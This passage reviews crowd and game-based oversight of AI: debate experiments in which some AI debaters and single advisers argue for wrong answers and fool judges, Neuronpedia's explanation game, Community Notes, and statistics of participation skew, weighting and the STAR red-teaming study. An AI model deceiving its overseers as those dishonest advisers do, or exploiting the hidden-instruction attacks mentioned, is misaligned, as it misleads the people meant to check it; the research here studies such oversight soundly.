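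Some AI-generated images mislead most of the people who see them. In Pavão's *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025), 165 people tried to separate difficult AI-generated images from real photographs. They were right 54% of the time and improved little with repeated attempts. In *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025), average accuracy on AI-generated images was higher, at 76%, but accuracy on individual images ranged from 32% to 99%. For the image that only 32% of people got right, adding more people to a majority vote would make the wrong verdict more likely.

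Detection is also only part of what an overseer does. A doctor checking an AI-written report already knows a machine wrote it and needs to find out whether it is correct.

### Judging between two arguing sides

Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way to help human overseers. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a person picks the winner. The hope is that lying is harder than exposing a lie, so a judge who couldn't answer the question alone can still tell which side is right.

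Michael and colleagues tested this with questions about science-fiction stories that the judges had not read. Debaters could read the whole story and show the judge short, verified quotations. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the judge heard from a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. The 19 participants, all employees of New York University, included 12 undergraduates from its debating team and six members of the research team.

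The judges stated a probability for each answer and competed on a leaderboard. Their score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they had given the correct answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. A judge who was 80% sure scored −0.32 if right and −2.32 if wrong, before any deduction for extra rounds. Under this rule, judges got the best expected score by stating their honest probabilities. The researchers paid them by the hour regardless of score.

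Judges were right 84% of the time after hearing human debaters and 74% of the time after hearing one human adviser. Dishonest advisers fooled them 40% of the time, often because the judge never extracted the crucial evidence, which an opponent could supply in a debate. Judges still made avoidable mistakes in debates. In 38% of the debates they got wrong, they had missed a clear argument from the honest side, and in 33% they had stopped too early.

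Debate had no advantage when GPT-4 replaced the experts. GPT-4 used evidence poorly and was bad at defending wrong answers. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got better results in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* by generating 16 versions of each argument and using the most persuasive. Their human judges scored 88% with debate, 78% with one adviser and 60% with no help. Letting judges question the debaters made no difference. In tests with AI judges, verdicts became more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when single advisers were.

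Both experiments depended on verified quotations from a text the judge couldn't see. Khan and colleagues point out that without them, a dishonest debater could invent a different story. Many real disputes have no text like this to quote from.

#### Debates about the real world

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate on claims about COVID-19, on which judges already had opinions. They recruited 34 judges with mainstream views and 34 sceptics. Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while a single adviser left it slightly lower, at 60.0%. When judges started with the right answer and the adviser argued against it, only 49.3% kept it.

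In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments, and gave the debaters no hidden text. They recruited participants so that about half would start with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser did not improve it. The debate group started about ten points lower than the single-adviser group, so its gain is larger than the final difference between the groups.

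| Study and debaters | Judges | Accuracy after debate | Accuracy after one adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human | 19 university employees | 84% | 74% |
| Michael and colleagues, AI | The same pool | 78% | 80% |
| Khan and colleagues, AI | 21 selected annotators | 88% | 78% |
| Rahman and colleagues, AI | 68 people from Prolific, a recruitment site | 70.1% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues, AI | People from Prolific | 57.6% | 48.8% |

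Debate's advantage of roughly ten points is fairly consistent, except with Michael's AI debaters. But single advisers in these studies were wrong half the time, far more often than a good AI system would be on most questions. The comparison therefore shows how debate protects against a bad adviser, not that people would do better with a debate than with an ordinary assistant. Accuracy of 57.6% is also too low for a verdict to be much use by itself.

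Carro and colleagues found that combining judges' verdicts helped. When they weighted the votes of small groups by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% afterwards. Discussion among the judges after the debate added nothing. Combining votes without discussion would suit an online game, since players could vote at different times.

A developer might still prefer AI judges. People outperformed them in Khan's study, but in Rahman and colleagues' study, AI judges with human-like personas scored 78.5%, compared with 70.1% for people. In Carro's study, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, although it lowered some other models' accuracy. GPT-5.2's score is far above the 70.1% for people, but many of those people, unlike GPT-5.2, had been chosen for their false beliefs. Independence is therefore a stronger reason than accuracy to use human judges, because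 an AI judge may share the debaters' blind spots.

### Neuronpedia's game

Players can also try to explain how a model works inside. Neuronpedia began in 2023 with the neurons of GPT-2 Small, an early language model. A neuron in such a model produces a number, called its activation, for each piece of text it processes. Players looked at texts that strongly activated a neuron and proposed what it was responding to. *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (Lin, 2025) describes this as a role-playing game with pixel art, collectibles, leaderboards and an item shop.

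No one has a list of correct explanations for neurons, so the game uses a scoring method from OpenAI. As The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI* explains, an AI model reads the proposed explanation and predicts how active the neuron would be on various texts. The score depends on how closely those predictions match the real activations.

This is a clever way to score an open-ended answer, but the score is still a proxy. Lin said on the funding site Manifund that the game tested explanations on the text that activated a neuron most. Suppose a neuron responds to "bank" only when it means the side of a river. If all the test texts are about rivers, "the word bank" will score as well as the more precise explanation.

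In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) address this problem by estimating how well an explanation fits all inputs, including those that barely activate the neuron. They found that crowdsourced checks can be noisy and expensive, but choosing the most informative inputs to show people cut the cost about 30-fold.

Players submitted over 10,000 explanations, and half scored higher than GPT-4's. If players and GPT-4 were equally good, we would expect about this result, but keeping the better explanation each time would still improve the collection.

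The game closed in early 2024. Lin says it served only one part of a specific research question, and that Neuronpedia could help more researchers by hosting data and tools. Scale probably made this an easy choice. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* had already released GPT-4's explanations of all 307,200 neurons in a version of GPT-2, though it acknowledged that people wrote better ones. Researchers were also moving from single neurons to "features", which are patterns of activity spread across many neurons. One early batch of features added about 295,000 pages to the site. By March 2025 Neuronpedia held more than 50 million explanations, so the players' contribution would be about 0.02% of the total.

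### Real players and recruited judges

Human or Not and Neuronpedia had volunteer players. The students in Real or Fake Text played for course credit, and the debate judges were recruits, many of whom had passed a selection process. The largest crowd did the kind of task that is easiest to score, and the best evidence that lay people can judge difficult answers comes from a few hundred recruits.

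Judging a debate also takes longer than playing most casual games. Rahman's sessions averaged about 11 minutes, compared with two minutes for a chat in Human or Not. None of these studies tested whether a large unpaid public would keep reading arguments with the same care. To show that millions of players could oversee AI, a project would need both the turnout of a detection game and the accuracy of a debate experiment, and no project here achieved both.

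### From a single test to continuing oversight

A correct verdict protects people only if someone acts on it. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) write that an overseer needs knowledge, the power to act, self-control and suitable intentions. Self-control includes staying attentive, which is difficult when a system rarely fails. Gaube and colleagues add that an intervention must be practical at the moment it is needed.

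Human or Not tested whether players could recognise a bot, but a correct guess changed nothing outside the game. A debate judge's verdict likewise had no effect on a system in use. An oversight game would need to send players current outputs, with enough information to check them, and pass on their findings quickly. It would also need to keep players alert between faults. Planted mistakes could help, but they would take up time that players could have spent on real outputs.

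Community Notes, on the social network X, comes closer to continuing oversight by volunteers, though it isn't a game. Contributors write and rate notes that add context to misleading posts. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed letting AI systems write notes too, while people alone would give the ratings that determine which notes appear. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes a related scheme in which volunteers also suggest changes to an AI-written draft. The AI revises the draft until its rating settles as helpful or two weeks have passed.

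Notes reach the wider public only if these volunteers rate them as helpful. In a field test, *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) found that raters judged 1.1% of AI-written notes unhelpful, compared with 4.1% of human ones. A larger share of the human notes received "helpful" status, but the AI notes tended to arrive later and collect fewer ratings. These ratings don't directly measure accuracy, since raters could find a persuasive but mistaken note helpful.

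According to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026), AI writers supported 86% growth in the number of notes shown widely on X. AI writers can draft far more notes than volunteers have time to rate, so the system now tries to direct volunteers to the notes most likely to succeed. This saves effort, but software then helps decide which AI-written notes people examine.

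## Who plays, how skill is spread, and what weighting does

A few players usually supply most of a game's data, a pattern known as participation skew, so the number of people who join is a poor guide to how many shaped the data. How much harm this does depends on whether the busiest players are also skilled, whether they resemble the people whose views matter, and who has already left. A project can do well on one of these and badly on another.

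### A few people do most of the work

Sauermann and Franzoni (2015), in *Crowd science user contribution patterns and their implications*, followed seven projects that opened on Zooniverse in 2010, each for its first 180 days. There were 100,386 participants, counting a person once for each project they joined. The busiest 10% of a project's participants supplied 71% to 88% of its classifications, with an average of 79%. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone contributes equally and approaches 1 when one person does everything, averaged 0.85.

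Later Zooniverse projects have varied more. Across 63 of them, the coefficient for the first 100 days ranged from 0.54 to 0.94. Supernova Hunters was the most unequal. It released a small batch of new data each week, so volunteers had to return promptly to get any. They appear to have been mostly men over 65, who may find it easier to keep to a weekly schedule.

On average, only 27% of people in the 2010 projects came back for a second day, but those who did supplied 85% of the classifications. Even people who were active on at least seven days took longer and longer breaks. Total activity fell over time, apart from spikes such as one that coincided with an article in *Time*. Sauermann and Franzoni conclude that crowds are better suited to working through an archive than to continuously monitoring live data. This is a serious problem for oversight, because an AI system's faults can appear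 when few people are taking part.

The busiest volunteers contributed more mainly because they spent more hours on the project. They also worked faster in six of the seven projects, by about 14% on average, but usually had no such advantage on their first day. They had learned to work faster and were not obviously more talented. Sauermann and Franzoni measured speed but not accuracy, so their data can't show whether the busiest volunteers also gave the best answers.

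These projects had few game elements and relied on interest in science. Sauermann and Franzoni expected games to show a similar pattern and noted that a very small number of players had made most of the score improvements in Foldit and Phylo.

### How many people's opinions are in the data?

The statistician Leslie Kish proposed a simple way to estimate how much precision unequal influence costs. If *n* people contribute, and CV is the standard deviation of their contributions divided by the mean, then:

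effective sample size = n / (1 + CV²)

When everyone contributes equally, CV is 0 and the effective sample size is *n*. In GameLabel-10K, the set of image preferences from a mobile game, 188 players gave an average of about 87 answers each, with a standard deviation of about 194:

188 / (1 + (194/87)²) = 188 / 5.97 ≈ 31

An estimate of the players' average taste would therefore be about as precise as one from 31 players with equal influence. Zhou reports that 16 players made nearly half of the choices and that one made more than 2,000. If those 16 like dramatic lighting, a model trained on the labels will probably produce a lot of it.

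The true figure for the published labels may be lower still. The average of 87 includes answers to seeded pairs, which every new player saw first. Players who left early or failed the seeded pairs supplied few or none of the usable labels.

On the other hand, the formula treats all of one player's answers as a single opinion repeated many times. Zipf and Valliant (2025), in *Design Effects and Effective Sample Size*, give a more flexible formula for answers that come in clusters. It divides the number of answers by:

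1 + ρ × (m − 1)

Here ρ measures how alike one person's answers are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than different people's answers, and 1 if they are identical. The cluster size *m* is an average weighted toward large clusters, and for GameLabel-10K it is about 520. If ρ is 0.1, the divisor is about 53, and the 16,000 or so answers are worth roughly 300 independent ones. If ρ is 1, they are worth 31, as in Kish's formula. ρ is probably much higher for questions of personal style than for questions such as whether a hand has six fingers.

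Zipf and Valliant warn that Kish's formula rests on "extremely restrictive assumptions" and can mislead when a survey gives people unequal weights for a good reason. The formula also measures only precision, not bias. A random sample of 31 people would give a rough but unbiased picture of public taste, whereas 31 fans of a historical war game might not.

A designer can reduce the skew by capping the number of answers per player, or by averaging each player's answers before averaging across players. Both methods give casual players more influence, but the cap discards data. Averaging gives someone who answered five questions as much weight as someone who answered 500, although five answers are a much noisier measure of a person's preferences.

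### Estimating skill without an answer key

Seeded items measure a player's skill using questions with known answers. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) shows how to estimate skill without known answers. The method was developed for cases where doctors record different facts about the same patient. It estimates the true answers together with a table of error rates for each person, which lists how often they give each answer when a particular answer is true.

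Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, work through an example with two categories and three annotators. Suppose the categories are harmful and harmless chatbot replies, and 20% of all replies are harmful. Three players judge the same reply:

| Player | Verdict | Chance of this verdict if the reply is harmful | Chance of this verdict if it is harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
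| A | Harmful | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| B | Harmful | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| C | Harmless | 0.10 | 0.80 |

Multiplying each column by the share of replies in that category gives:

harmful: 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975

harmless: 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768

The probability that the reply is harmful is 0.00975 / (0.00975 + 0.0768), or about 11%, although two of the three players called it harmful. The probability is this low because A and B often raise false alarms, C rarely misses a harmful reply, and most replies are harmless.

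The error rates are unknown at the start, so the calculation can begin by provisionally treating the majority's verdicts as correct and counting how often each player departs from them. Those counts give initial error rates, which give new probabilities for every reply, and those probabilities give better error rates. In the next count, this reply would add 0.11 to the harmful replies that A identified correctly and 0.89 to the harmless replies that A wrongly flagged. The calculation repeats until the numbers stop changing.

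The method handles some bad players well. Someone who answers "harmful" 90% of the time regardless of the reply has no effect on the result, because both products include the same 0.9. A player who is always wrong is as informative as one who is always right, once the method has detected the pattern. But if too many players are consistently wrong, the method can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

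Passonneau and Carpenter used the method on crowd workers' judgments of which meaning a word had in a sentence. It gave most labels a high certainty, even for words on which trained annotators had often disagreed, and the data cost less than half as much as with the conventional approach. But that certainty depends on the method's assumptions. One, described in *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024), is that people's answers are independent once the true answer is fixed. If many players consulted the same chatbot, the method would wrongly count their agreement as evidence of reliability.

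### The best player or the average player?

Finding the most skilled players is very useful when a project needs only one good solution or one real fault. Suppose one person in 1,000 can solve a protein puzzle or break a well-defended chatbot. A random group of 40 people has about a 4% chance of including such a person, while a game with 5,000 players has more than a 99% chance. If the task takes more than a day and only 27% of players return, the game's chance falls to about 74%, assuming that skilled players leave as often as everyone else.

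Skewed participation does little harm in these cases. In Gray Swan's contest on hidden instructions, Dziemian and colleagues found that the four most widely effective groups of near-identical attacks each came from a single player. The organisers had no reason to give those players less weight for being unusual.

Data about what people value should reflect the whole range of views, not just the best answer. A player can read a question more carefully than others do, but can't be more skilled at holding an opinion. Methods that estimate players' reliability from how often they agree with others assume one true answer, so they rate frequent dissenters as less skilled.

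*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) demonstrated the problem with 150 simulated annotators, 80% in a majority group and 20% in a minority. The two groups held opposite opinions on some items. Majority voting, the Dawid–Skene method and three related methods recovered the majority's opinion accurately, but they got the minority's opinion wrong more often as the share of these divisive items rose.

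Their alternative, NUTMEG, estimates a separate true answer for each group as well as each person's reliability. In the simulation, it recovered both groups' opinions well, though less accurately for the minority. Each item had only five labels, so about a third of items would have had none from a minority annotator. The simulation also suited the method, because everyone in a group shared the same underlying opinion. Real groups disagree internally, and NUTMEG would treat a dissenter within a group as unreliable.

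Real data show similar damage. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) used AI safety ratings from 123 people and an opinion survey of 207 Mechanical Turk workers. Other checks had already identified 19 people in the first set and 40 in the second as spammers. The researchers ranked everyone with three common reliability measures, removed the lowest scorers, and compared the remaining answers with those of the genuine participants.

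Removing more than about 5% of people moved the average answer away from the genuine one, whichever measure was used. Filtering with these measures often removed people who disagreed and kept the spammers. Most spammers' answers looked much like everyone else's, and the spammers who stood out tended to repeat the same answer. Someone who always clicks the most popular answer will agree with other people more often than a thoughtful person with unusual views will.

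Only two of the 22 datasets that Fleisig and colleagues considered had the information their analysis needed, so the 5% figure is not a general rule, but it is a useful warning to designers who filter heavily. Borderlands Science discarded about two-thirds of its solutions, partly because they were unlike the others, which made sense for aligning genes. The same filter on moral judgments would remove many of the people whose disagreement the project was supposed to record. Attention checks and records of how long people spend on a question are safer because they don't depend on a person's opinion.

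### Reweighting the players who turned up

Post-stratification is the standard way to make a lopsided sample match a population. It divides people into groups, such as men and women, and gives each person a weight equal to their group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample.

In the Moral Machine, 27% of the players who gave their details were women. If women make up half of the population, each woman gets a weight of 0.50/0.27, or about 1.85, and each man a weight of 0.50/0.73, or about 0.68. Suppose 80% of the women and 60% of the men favour some rule. The raw result is 65% in favour, and the weighted result is 70%.

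This weighting reduces precision somewhat. By Kish's formula, 1,000 players with these weights give about as much precision as 790 equally weighted ones. The loss rises steeply when a group is rare among players. If two players in 1,000 belong to a group that makes up 10% of the population, each of them counts 50 times, and one careless click can noticeably change the result.

Weighting can't help a group with no players, because there are no answers to multiply. A designer could merge people over 75 with those aged 60 to 74, but this assumes the two groups think alike.

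Post-stratification also can't correct for players who differ from the rest of their own group. Suppose 10% of older people play a game and 70% of them favour a rule, while only 40% of older people who don't play favour it. True support among older people is 43%. Post-stratification would give older players more weight but still estimate the group's support at 70%. Adding more players of the same kind would make this wrong estimate look more certain. The designer could add further categories, such as education or how often people play games, but would need to know how common each category is in the population.

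Many games collect no demographic data about their players, so their results can't be weighted. Zhou stored only an anonymous identifier and a labelling record for each player, so nobody can reweight GameLabel-10K by age, sex or country.

### Choosing the players instead

A project can also recruit the people it needs. For *STAR*, a red-teaming study at Google DeepMind, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) recruited 313 people chosen to vary in gender and ethnicity. Of the 313, 225 attacked a language model, producing 8,360 conversations, and most participants also judged other people's attacks. The researchers paid by time, so participants had no financial reason to rush.

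Each attacker received a randomly generated assignment that specified which rule the model should break, how aggressive to be and what kind of use to imitate. The attacker chose the topic. If the rule concerned hate speech or stereotypes, the assignment also named a target group, such as Black women. Uneven participation matters less under this system because researchers, rather than players, decide where most of the effort goes.

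The assignments influenced what people tried. In samples of nearly 4,000 conversations each, 1,013 from STAR fell into a cluster on gender and racial bias, compared with 45 from the DEF CON contest. The DEF CON contestants had different goals, so this difference doesn't make STAR's coverage better overall. None of the red-teaming datasets that Weidinger and colleagues examined fully overlapped with the conversations that real users had reported as bad.

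The researchers also tested whether it matters who attacks and who judges. Members of the targeted group made half of the attacks on it, and other people made the rest. The two sets of attackers did not differ significantly in success. Among judges, members of the targeted group found that the model had broken the hate-speech rule in 50% of cases, compared with 41% for other people. For stereotypes the figures were 44% and 41%, not a significant difference. Members of the targeted group more often objected to indirect references and to "positive" stereotypes.

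The difference on hate speech doesn't prove that either set of judges was right. Weidinger and colleagues argue that the people a remark targets have relevant experience and a stronger claim to decide whether it is offensive. A reliability score can't settle whose judgment should count. Using an ordinary majority vote is also a choice about whose judgment counts, and it favours whichever group has the most players.

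STAR also preserved disagreement instead of settling it by vote. Two people judged each conversation on a four-point scale and explained their reasons. If they were at least two points apart, a third person read both explanations and gave a separate judgment, and the researchers kept all three. The explanations showed that some disputes were about the instructions, such as whether a fictional story containing a stereotype breaks the rule. A project could resolve these disputes by rewriting the rule, but it could not identify their cause from vote counts alone.

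These results suggest that an open contest could collect attacks while a recruited panel judges the ones whose harm people dispute. The evidence comes from one model and two kinds of harm, and it doesn't show how volunteers would do, because all the attackers were paid recruits.

Weidinger and colleagues also could not recruit as many non-binary people, Asian men and Hispanic men as they wanted. They could at least identify and report these shortfalls, which would be impossible in a game that collects no demographic data about its players.
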